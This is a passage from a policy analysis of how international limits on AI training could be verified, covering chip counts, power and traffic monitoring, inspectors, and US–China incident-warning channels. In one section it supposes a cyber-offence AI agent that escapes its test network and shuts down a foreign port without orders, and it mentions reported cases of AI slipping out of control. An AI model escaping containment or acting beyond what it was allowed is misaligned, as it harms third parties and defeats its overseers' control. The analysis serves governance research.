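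### Counting chips and looking for hidden ones

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and several small data centres may be able to work together as one. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that no one removes any. Other inspectors would track new chips from the factory. States could start this immediately if they agreed to the visits.

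A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip appear further away than it is. A state could defeat the check by extracting the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies, because another device near the server could then answer in the chip's place.

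The count has to be very accurate. If a state has three million H100s and inspectors miss 1% of them, the 30,000 uncounted chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 96 days. Chips sold before the agreement would be the hardest to find, because inspectors would have to reconstruct years of sales, resales and smuggling.

States would therefore also look for undeclared sites. Satellites can photograph buildings and power lines, and infrared cameras can pick up waste heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that analysts could detect a site with the computing capacity of about 10,000 H100 chips. But that estimate comes from a single analysis of open sources, which does not establish the smallest site that analysts could find. Researchers have also done little work on deliberate concealment. A government that expected satellite surveillance could put its chips inside a steelworks or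 an existing commercial data centre.

An agreement can at least protect this kind of monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use its own monitoring tools and forbade the other to interfere with them. Uppsala University (2026) suggests a similar rule for AI, which would be new in a multilateral AI treaty. A government would give up little by accepting it, since rivals' satellites already photograph its territory.

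### Checking the declared work

A declaration that a data centre spent the month answering customers' questions is of little use if nobody can check it. Several proposals would require operators to record their work in a form they cannot change without being detected.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to do this with the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds random sampling and a sealed place to examine the samples. Together, the two designs would work roughly like this:

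1. Devices on the network cables compute a hash of all the traffic, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the traffic from its hash, but any change to the traffic would produce a different one.
2. The monitoring state keeps the hashes and the times, so the operator cannot change its story later.
3. The operator declares what work it did.
4. The monitoring state picks some records at random, and the operator has to produce data that match their hashes.
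5. Computers cut off from outside networks examine those data and report only whether they fit the declaration. They could do this by running part of the work again.

Random sampling can reduce the number of records inspectors need to check. Suppose an operator with 30,000 H100s hides a run of 10²⁴ operations among 96 days of ordinary work, so that the hidden run is 1% of the total. If 1% of the records are false and inspectors can recognise a false one, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ chance of finding at least one, or about 95%. The same 300 checks would work almost as well in a data centre ten times the size if 1% of its records were false.

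Real checks would be harder. A hidden run could account for 1% of the computing but much less of the outside traffic, so inspectors would have to choose their sample by computing time. Rounding can make two runs of the same AI job give slightly different results, which a cheat could exploit. Baker and colleagues also list spotting code written to pass a partial re-run as an unsolved problem. And both governments would have to trust the computers that examine the samples, although each would suspect the other of tampering with them.

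Inspectors would then add up the verified work and subtract it from what the chips could have done. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a related system in which companies log every job and the chip-hours it used, to show how much of their computing goes into making AI more capable. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If an inspection of 30,000 H100s over 96 days had the same error, about 6 × 10²⁴ operations would remain unexplained. That would be acceptable under a limit of 10²⁵ operations, but it would leave room for six runs of 10²⁴ operations each.

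### What electricity reveals

Power use is a useful measure for inspectors because they can check it without seeing any data. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). That is an average of 150 kilowatts, about what a supermarket uses. A frontier training run stands out much more, but inspectors cannot tell it from a climate simulation by power use alone.

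More detailed measurements can help. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a coil around the cable to record 23.4 hours of the current feeding an AI chip. A computer model learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or doing inference, which means running a finished AI model, and raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. The model did not need examples of AI training, so disguising training in a way inspectors had never seen would not be enough to avoid detection.

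Kimpson tried five ways of disguising training, and the monitor still flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training. When the chip alternated between training and declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That is a strong result for a prototype, but a data centre has many more chips. At the same false alarm rate per chip, inspectors monitoring 30,000 chips separately would get about 3,400 false alarms an hour. The real rate is uncertain because the estimate rests on a single false alarm. A banned run would last days or weeks, so inspectors could wait for repeated alarms.

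A more serious weakness is that the monitor has to learn from recordings that contain only the declared work. When Kimpson let training contaminate these recordings, the monitor could later miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips run during the recording. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, also from 2026, found that without on-site sensors, a meter, declarations and re-running the work constrain hidden computing only weakly.

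### Chips that report on themselves

The chips themselves would provide the most complete record of how they are used. An H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults. Software can access the counters, so a government that owned the chips could probably falsify the counts.

Ansari describes a design that adds up to 10,000 small security blocks to each chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Each would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together the blocks would add at most 400 million transistors to a chip that has 80 billion, or 0.5%. A second design puts a separate processor between the AI chip and the outside world and seals both inside a case that reacts to tampering. This design is easier to protect, but if someone breaks into that one processor, the whole system fails.

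Chip designers would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and the new chips would need another four years to become widespread enough. If work began in January 2027, they would therefore reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more optimistic timeline for one version of the sealed processor, which engineers could perhaps design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips.

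Ansari also argues that AI chips do not have to be tamper-proof. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts seals on nuclear equipment that a determined state could cut, but a cut seal would alert inspectors. A similar standard for AI chips would be much easier to meet, though somebody would still have to inspect the seals.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Physical access can make up for much of the missing technology. An inspector who lives beside a data centre can watch the cables, count the machines and check that nobody has moved them. Uppsala University's analysis of past arms control agreements found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting one another did. The analysis suggests that an AI agreement should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with visits as a backup. For the next few years, an agreement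 may have to rely mainly on inspectors instead, because they are available and most of the monitoring equipment is not.

Whistleblower programmes need even less technology. States could set up secure channels, protect people who report secret projects and pay them well. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes simple and almost ready, but say their effectiveness is unknown. If each of 200 people on a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. But the chances are not independent when everyone on the project fears the same security service. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, did not leave until 1989.

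The readiness of these methods varies widely:

| Method | Main approach | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, chip counts and cameras | Oversight | Usable now, if states grant access |
| Whistleblower channels and interviews | Oversight | Nearly ready, but effectiveness unknown |
| Satellites and national intelligence | Oversight | In use, but weak against small or disguised sites |
| Cloud companies' usage records | Oversight | In use for billing, but easy for an uncooperative operator to falsify |
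| Power and current sensors | Infrastructure | Building meters exist, chip-level monitors are prototypes |
| Network devices that hash traffic | Infrastructure and proof | Designs |
| Re-running samples on jointly trusted computers | Proof | Proposed, with several unsolved problems |
| Secure meters inside chips | Infrastructure | Years of development needed |
| Cryptographic proof of a whole training run | Proof | Early research |

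Ansari rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs, such as secure meters and proofs of training, are the least mature. Existing methods work best when the operator cooperates. For example, software that classifies jobs from their use of power, memory and networks recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it.

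### A draft agreement built around chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows what a state might have to accept if the limit were very low. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and ordinary companies.

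The cap is low because the training limit is low. Sixteen H100s would need almost five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. With a limit of 10²⁶ and the same five-year margin, states could leave groups of up to 1,600 H100s unmonitored. A lower limit therefore requires states to monitor many more sites as well as forbid more training.

Intelligence agencies and police would locate the existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. The inspectors would start by distinguishing training from inference, so that people could keep using existing AI models. As secure chips became available, the authorities could allow more uses with fewer inspections. Separate bans on some AI research would depend mostly on interviews and whistleblowers, since a researcher may need very few chips to test a new idea.

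Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement. They also expect it to delay useful AI, end the American lead, expose some sensitive information and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting because they believe superintelligence could cause human extinction. A reader who considers that very unlikely will find the draft disproportionate, but can still use its method to work out what a looser limit would require.

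The plan for hidden chips is its weakest part. A hundred secret groups of 16 H100s could together perform 10²⁴ operations in 18 days if they could train one model efficiently over ordinary internet connections. No group would break a rule on its own, so inspectors would have to discover that the groups were cooperating.

### When better monitoring also makes better spying

A state may refuse to be monitored even by a perfect sensor. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, examines this problem in *Proving the Negative* (2026), the War on the Rocks essay that placed frontier computing between nuclear technology and biotechnology. He imagines an American–Chinese agreement under which each side declares its largest training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them. The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was doing, without limiting what either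 could build.

Suppose a data centre reports only how many chip-hours it used each week. After a year, an analyst could probably tell when the laboratory starts training new models, how often its equipment breaks down and how quickly the government could move chips to military work. An AI system that combined the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and power data could infer more. The other side could also keep the reports and analyse them this way years later.

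Daley argues that this can set off a feedback loop. A state that fears such inferences provides less data. The other side then becomes less certain that the state is complying, and opponents of the agreement cite this uncertainty to demand more access. More access increases the state's fear of spying. Better AI analysis speeds up the loop because it finds more violations and secrets in the same data. In Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, better monitoring can make a deal harder to reach even if it raises the chance of detection.

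The argument is persuasive, though nobody has observed this loop in an AI agreement. The argument may also exaggerate how much harm inspections add. Intelligence services will use AI to study foreign data centres with or without a treaty, so a government should ask how much more they would learn from the monitoring. They might learn fairly little more about a large commercial data centre, whose size and power supply are already public, but they could learn a great deal more about a military one.

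Daley's remedy is "filterability". The inspection system should separate the information needed to judge compliance from everything else, rather than relying only on inspectors' promises to ignore what they do not need. The inspected state should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The sensor used to distinguish between Soviet missiles under the INF Treaty did part of this, because it was built for that one purpose.

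Cryptography offers a more general method. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes techniques that let one state run agreed code on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine without revealing the data. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security centre, likewise favours records that reveal tampering and proofs that disclose nothing about a model's weights. The idea has supporters in both the United States and China, although proving one small computation is very different from proving months of work by thousands of chips.

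Daley reports that recent work on minimal disclosure measured how much information such checks leak, and reduced it, in six limited verification tasks. Measuring leakage lets engineers test and improve the checks. But the tests did not show that a whole inspection system could keep secrets from a hostile government, which could repeat its questions and combine the answers with its own intelligence.

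Even if inspectors can ask only yes-or-no questions, they can learn a lot by asking many of them. Each answer can halve the number of possibilities, so twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one from more than a million. An agreement would therefore have to limit how many questions inspectors ask and who chooses them, as well as what each answer contains.

### How much certainty is enough

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate, not seismological findings. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

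Opponents of a test ban also argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The physics was sound, but digging such a cavity and hiding the work would have been difficult. AI offers many more possibilities for evasion, because almost anyone can imagine a new way to disguise a computation. No agreement will ever be good enough if it has to defeat all of them.

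In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws the same lesson from nuclear verification and advises against planning around the worst case. Daley suggests agreeing in advance which kinds of cheating a system must catch, then having independent teams test it and publish the error rates. Some details of the tests would have to stay secret so that people could not use them to cheat. The two sides could then debate whether a 90% chance of detecting a 10²⁵ run within two weeks was enough, which would be much more useful than debating whether AI is "verifiable".

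How quickly checks detect a run deserves as much attention as how certain their findings are. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 17 days on 30,000 B200s, so it could start and finish between two monthly inspections.

### What chip checks would miss

Checks on training compute are much less useful once a model has been trained. Training a model with a trillion weights may take millions of chip-days, but at one byte per weight the finished model fills one terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second internet connection can transfer that in about 13 minutes. If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, counting chips will not recover them.

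Developers can also make a finished model more capable by training it further, giving it better tools or letting it spend longer on each problem. None of these requires a new training run above the limit, and the last requires no training at all. States would therefore have to monitor inference as well, which runs on many more computers and involves the private requests of millions of people.

Checks on chips can also miss small specialised models. A model that designs proteins or viral genomes does not have to write essays or software, so it may need only a tiny fraction of the computing used to train a general model. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in 18 days. For biological risks, controlling access to the most dangerous data and screening orders for synthetic DNA may be more useful than counting chips.

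Frontier training leaves a much larger physical trace than biological weapons work, but a finished model is as easy to copy as a hacking tool. An agreement that relies on monitoring chips therefore works only if violations are detected during training.

### The case for starting anyway

Even the optimistic case for verification depends on further preparation. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), Mauricio Baker, a researcher at RAND, argues that preparation could reduce the difficulties to a level that states managed with nuclear weapons. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up an incomplete inspection system early, with the legal powers to fill its gaps quickly if a crisis made leaders willing. Two years later, Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every technical problem they had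 identified, but warned that a state could probably get around the chip and sensor layers until researchers made much more progress.

Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* reaches a similar conclusion about data centres. One workable scheme would combine simple, single-purpose checking devices with a data centre that both sides had verified. According to the paper, the prospects are much worse for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where the political obstacles are severe.

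Some critics question whether the nuclear comparison helps at all. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, notes critics' objection that AI is digital and hard to detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, but no comparable method can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

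The optimists and the doubters disagree partly because they have different things in mind to verify. The optimists have a good case that limits on large training runs can be verified, because inspectors can measure chips, electricity and network traffic. The doubters are right that a promise that a model is safe or that a weapon will behave as intended can't be verified this way, because no sensor in a data centre can establish either.

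Even training limits still face political objections. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that law, commerce and sovereignty may become obstacles before technology does. Uppsala University (2026) expects oversight of frontier models to stay selective, because states will find deep access to systems and training data hard to justify. Dodge and Hochberg would reject AI arms control altogether because they expect China to evade it. Better verification would partly answer their objection, but it would not persuade someone who thinks the United States should keep racing even if China complied.

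Governments could begin with trials that do not require a treaty. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects with companies and tests in which experts try to defeat the equipment. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Daley cites the scientists who spent two decades developing ways to monitor nuclear tests before states signed a comprehensive ban in 1996, though AI negotiators could not wait that long.

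If states wanted to halt training before the verification equipment was ready, they would probably have to shut data centres down and use inspectors and satellites to confirm that the centres stayed off. This suggestion comes from David (in Somerville) (2026), *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a summary by a blogger who disclaims expertise. An idle data centre is much easier to check than a busy one. But a shutdown would stop the hospitals, banks and armed forces that relied on those machines, so governments would accept it only if they were very frightened. With working sensors and trusted records, they could turn most of the machines back on.

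## Warning other states of incidents

Governments can warn each other about AI accidents long before they have trusted sensors in each other's data centres. They don't have to limit AI or admit inspectors to do so, and the state that sends a warning chooses what to reveal. Yet states have had warning and reporting systems for biology and cybersecurity for years, and have used them much less than they promised to.

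### Annual reports under the biological weapons ban

The confidence-building returns that BWC members agreed on in 1986 and expanded in 1991 are due every April. The forms cover laboratories, biological defence, outbreaks, plants that make vaccines for people, each government's policy on publishing biological research, its laws on dangerous microbes and any offensive or defensive weapons programme it has run since 1946.

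Many members of the Biological Weapons Convention submit no annual return, even in years when participation is high. In a typical year, about a third of the returns are public, and only other members can read the rest. The convention's few staff collect the returns but have no mandate to check them.

The forms also leave out plants that make animal vaccines or grow microbes for industry, although such plants could produce a weapon. They do not include a list of laboratory accidents either. And a government can lie, as the Soviet Union did when it submitted returns from 1987 onward without mentioning its offensive programme.

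An annual form is too slow for warning other states of an emergency. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, because an honest warning would have revealed that it was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments could be similarly tempted to hide the cause of a military AI accident if the AI system was secret or illegal.

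### Cyber hotlines and contact lists

In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on three ways to communicate about cyber incidents. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical data about malicious software. Their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which were already staffed 24 hours a day to exchange notices about missiles, would also relay urgent questions about cyberattacks. A secure telephone line would connect an official at the White House with an official at Russia's Security Council.

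The best-known use of this channel came on 31 October 2016, about a week before the American presidential election. Russian hackers had stolen emails from the Democratic Party, and the White House warned Moscow through the nuclear centres against further interference. The Russian reply was noncommittal. American officials saw no tampering with the vote count on election day, but nobody outside the Russian government can tell whether the warning helped prevent it.

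As far as anyone knows, Russia did not use the links in June 2017, when a malicious program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Western governments attribute the program to Russian military intelligence, and the White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. A prompt warning might have spared some of the victims, but it would also have meant admitting responsibility, which Russia still denies.

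A newer channel between the United States and Russia led to arrests in January 2022, when Russia detained 14 alleged members of the ransomware gang REvil and said it had acted on a US request. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later, and in April a Russian official said the United States had closed the channel.

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States, Russia and Ukraine, adopted 11 voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. Members name contact points and may ask for consultations when an incident could lead to a misunderstanding. The measures did not prevent the attack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015, and there is little public evidence that they have calmed any serious crisis.

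In May 2024 the United Nations opened a global directory in which each state can list a diplomat and a technical expert to contact about cyber incidents. More than 110 states had joined by 2025. The UN sends test messages to check whether the contacts respond. The directory has not decided the outcome of any publicly known crisis, but this is weak evidence of failure, because states would keep a successful exchange private. At the least, the directory saves officials who have just found an intrusion from spending the first few hours looking for someone to contact.

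### The maritime talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officers normally meet every year to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft, under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement that their defence ministries signed in 1998. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union went further and set rules for ships, including a ban on simulated attacks.

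The talks did not help much in their first emergency. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. American diplomats complained that Chinese officials did not answer their calls in the first hours. But in September, officers from both sides met under the agreement to discuss how to avoid another collision.

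China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 over a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed in April 2024. In February 2023, during the suspension, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. So Beijing has sometimes withheld communication to show displeasure, even when it was most needed, and it could do the same with an AI channel. Still, the maritime talks have lasted more than 25 years, and they keep a group of officers on each side familiar with the other's procedures.

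### The AI channel agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments' earlier AI talks, held in Geneva in 2024, had modest results apart from the later statement on nuclear weapons, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The choice of delegates was part of the problem. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

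On 20 September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reports that nobody had explained which agencies would run the system or what would trigger an alert. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), the plan included an emergency hotline, and the risks under discussion included AI agents that escape control.

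Days earlier, CNN had reported that a chatbot was the source of a false claim in an American intelligence report that spring, which suggested that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. TechSpot writes that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials checked the intelligence report more closely. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, suggests that this incident led to the talks, but notes that neither government has connected the two.

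A hotline might not have helped in that case. The Americans thought their information was correct, and calling the ship owner's government beforehand could have ruined the surprise they were planning. A senior analyst stopped the operation by checking the source.

After Xi's visit to Washington, each government published its own account of what they had agreed: the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages, which differ mainly in their labels:

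| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

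"Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American text probably does not limit the channel to machines far more capable than people. But neither text defines an incident, so an American official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary model could use the term as an excuse.

The two governments also seem to see the talks differently. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the September meeting as the first AI dialogue under the existing trade consultations. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry wants the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI worldwide. The Chinese summary of the visit separately mentions a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum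 on crisis communication.

The next exchange took place around the Shenzhen summit in November. Beforehand, Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The result that Bessent publicised after the summit, a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, covers neither point, and as far as is publicly known, the channel has been promised but not built.

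### What a drafter has to decide

Defining an incident is difficult. According to Huxiu, the British research group CLTR recorded 306 cases of AI slipping out of control in July 2026 alone. If governments had to report every such case, the channel would carry about ten alerts a day, and officials would soon stop reading them carefully. If they had to report only "serious threats to national security", each government could decide that nothing qualified. Huxiu writes that the definition is unsettled and that Beijing does not want one side to control it.

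The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks offer a model for deciding when a government should warn others of an AI incident. A government must notify the organisation of an outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade. For AI, the four criteria could be that an AI system acted without authorisation, that it harmed an important system abroad, that it is still active, and that the other government could mistake the incident for an attack.

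Such a test would leave out some dangerous mistakes. For example, the chatbot that invented a nuclear cargo did what an analyst had asked, though badly, and caused no damage. To cover such errors, drafters would need a separate rule for military operations, such as requiring a person to check the sources before anyone acts on an AI-generated claim.

The drafter also has to decide who will send and receive warnings. Bessent leads for the American side, and Huxiu reports that China has not clearly named a counterpart. Trade officials may be good at negotiating the channel, but they are poorly suited to receiving alerts at night. A centre with staff on duty all night would be better, as the United States and Russia recognised in 2013 when they reused their nuclear centres. It would need engineers who could understand the message and a quick way to reach someone with authority over the armed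 forces.

Speed matters more for AI than for disease. Health officials have 48 hours to assess an outbreak and another 24 to report it. An AI agent could do a great deal of damage in three days, and the victim might retaliate sooner. A short first message within an hour or two of discovery, with corrections later, would be more useful than a complete account the following week.

Governments will want to withhold some details, and an agreement can let them, as the treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents does. States adopted that treaty five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. A state whose reactor leaks across a border must give the time, place and nature of the accident, but it may choose whether to report an accident with a nuclear weapon. An alert about an AI agent could similarly leave out the model's weights, the customer and the purpose of the work. It should always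 include the affected systems, the network addresses the agent used, whether the agent is still running and how to stop it.

Even that much can be sensitive. If an agent got in through a flaw that nobody had fixed, a warning reveals the flaw to the recipient state, whose hackers could then use it elsewhere. The sender could reduce this danger by telling the software's maker at the same time.

A government can't warn other states about an accident it doesn't know about. Private companies run most frontier models, so they would have to report first, and current rules are too slow or too narrow for this. The European Union's code of practice for large AI models gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days, and its category for loss of control covers only incidents that cause death or injury. China requires operators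 of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within an hour, but that rule does not cover the developer of an AI that caused the incident.

### If an AI agent shuts down a foreign port

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that finds and exploits software flaws. At midnight in Beijing, or 11 a.m. in Washington, the agent escapes its test network. An hour later, it has stopped the cranes at a Chinese port and cut power to part of the city. No one is hurt, and the agent acted without orders. Chinese engineers trace the traffic to a data centre that also serves the Pentagon.

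Under SB 53, the company might not have to report the blackout as a loss of control, because it injured nobody. Under the European timetable, the company would have two days to report it. China's leaders would probably have to decide how to respond well before that deadline, with evidence pointing to the American military.

With a working channel, the company would call an American duty centre as soon as it noticed, and the centre would call its Chinese counterpart. By 2 a.m. in Beijing, Chinese engineers could have the agent's addresses and instructions for blocking it. The American government would confirm that it had not ordered the operation and promise an update every few hours.

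Chinese officials would still wonder whether to believe this, since a government that had launched a deliberate attack might also call it an accident. Some invented numbers show what a call can do. Suppose they start out thinking that an attack and an accident are equally likely. They expect a warning after 80% of accidents, and a false warning after 40% of attacks. Then:

- if a warning arrives, the chance of an attack falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 33%;
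- if no warning arrives, it rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

A warning somewhat reassures other states, but once a warning channel exists, silence alarms them more than it would without one, so states should not open a channel unless they intend to staff it.

A warning that an incident was an accident is more convincing if it includes something an attacker would not want to give away, such as a working method for stopping the agent. If only 10% of attackers would share such a method, and honest governments would share one after 80% of accidents, then receiving it lowers the probability that the incident was an attack from 50% to about 11%.

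Giving a warning becomes much harder if the agent belongs to an intelligence service that was already inside the port's network, because the service would have to admit to the intrusion to explain the accident. It might say nothing, as Russia did over NotPetya, or persuade a company to take the blame. An agreement could make silence less tempting by providing that sending an alert does not by itself mean accepting legal responsibility. That would ease worries about embarrassment and lawsuits, but it probably wouldn't persuade a service to reveal an operation it badly wanted to keep secret.

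### Whether warnings help

Supporters of these measures expect regular contact to matter more than any single alert. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) recommend that the United States and China develop "a habit of talking" before they need it. Officials who already know each other can judge a strange message more quickly, and regular test calls reveal disconnected lines and bad translations before an emergency.

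Both governments also have their own reasons to take part. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes a fear in Beijing that American companies will develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving its telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. This gives China a reason to support rules on misuse and crisis communication. The talks have also survived a serious quarrel. Huxiu notes that on 8 September American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, and China still joined the talks less than two weeks later. It probably helped that export controls on chips were not on the agenda.

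There are good reasons to expect little from the channel in a confrontation over Taiwan. Calls went unanswered in 2001 and 2023, the maritime talks were suspended, and Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report experts' doubts about whether the two rivals trust each other enough. These reasons are weaker for an accident that neither government wanted, because both would gain from a quick explanation.

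A more serious worry is that warnings will replace restraint. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the dialogue and the channel would not slow AI development in either country and include no verification or enforcement. Leaders could still present them as proof that they were dealing with the danger. In September Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

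It is hard to show that the channel displaced anything, though, since the two governments were not close to agreeing on a limit. Lonergan would judge it as a confidence-building measure, by whether it reduces the risk of an accidental conflict. By that standard, even a modest channel is worth having as long as someone answers it. But the channel depends on the state responsible for an incident choosing to disclose it. If that state hides what happened, other governments have to find out for themselves and decide whether to accuse it.

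## Responding to a suspected violation

Discovering a hidden violation can take decades, and persuading other governments that it happened can take even longer. The largest known breach of the Biological Weapons Convention lasted about twenty years, and Western scientists were still arguing over the best clue to it when the government responsible confessed.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 as one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official copies. A year later it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines while secretly helping the army develop weapons. Biopreparat brought modern genetics and a convincing cover to the army's existing germ weapons programme. Estimates of their combined workforce run as high as 60,000. According to a former director, one plant in Kazakhstan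 could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of war.

The best clue was the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in April 1979. In March 1980 the United States asked about the deaths, and Moscow blamed infected meat. The explanation was plausible because anthrax occurs in livestock in the region, and the KGB had taken the hospital records that might have disproved it. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the same explanation in the United States. Several scientists found it convincing, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had advised the US government on biological weapons.

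Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had meanwhile hidden tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, which later showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant on 2 April 1979. Animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The team published its results in 1994, fifteen years after the leak. Inspectors with access to the hospitals and victims' families could probably have reached the same conclusion within weeks.

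Defectors exposed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, told British intelligence about the programme in 1989. George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev but kept it from the public, partly because they wanted his reforms to succeed. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat, reached the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account.

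That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the convention, and banned it by decree. He also acknowledged that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk in 1979, when he was the region's Communist Party chief. Russia says the programme ended, but the United States still has doubts about Russian activities, as the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* notes.

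### Visits that never reached the military sites

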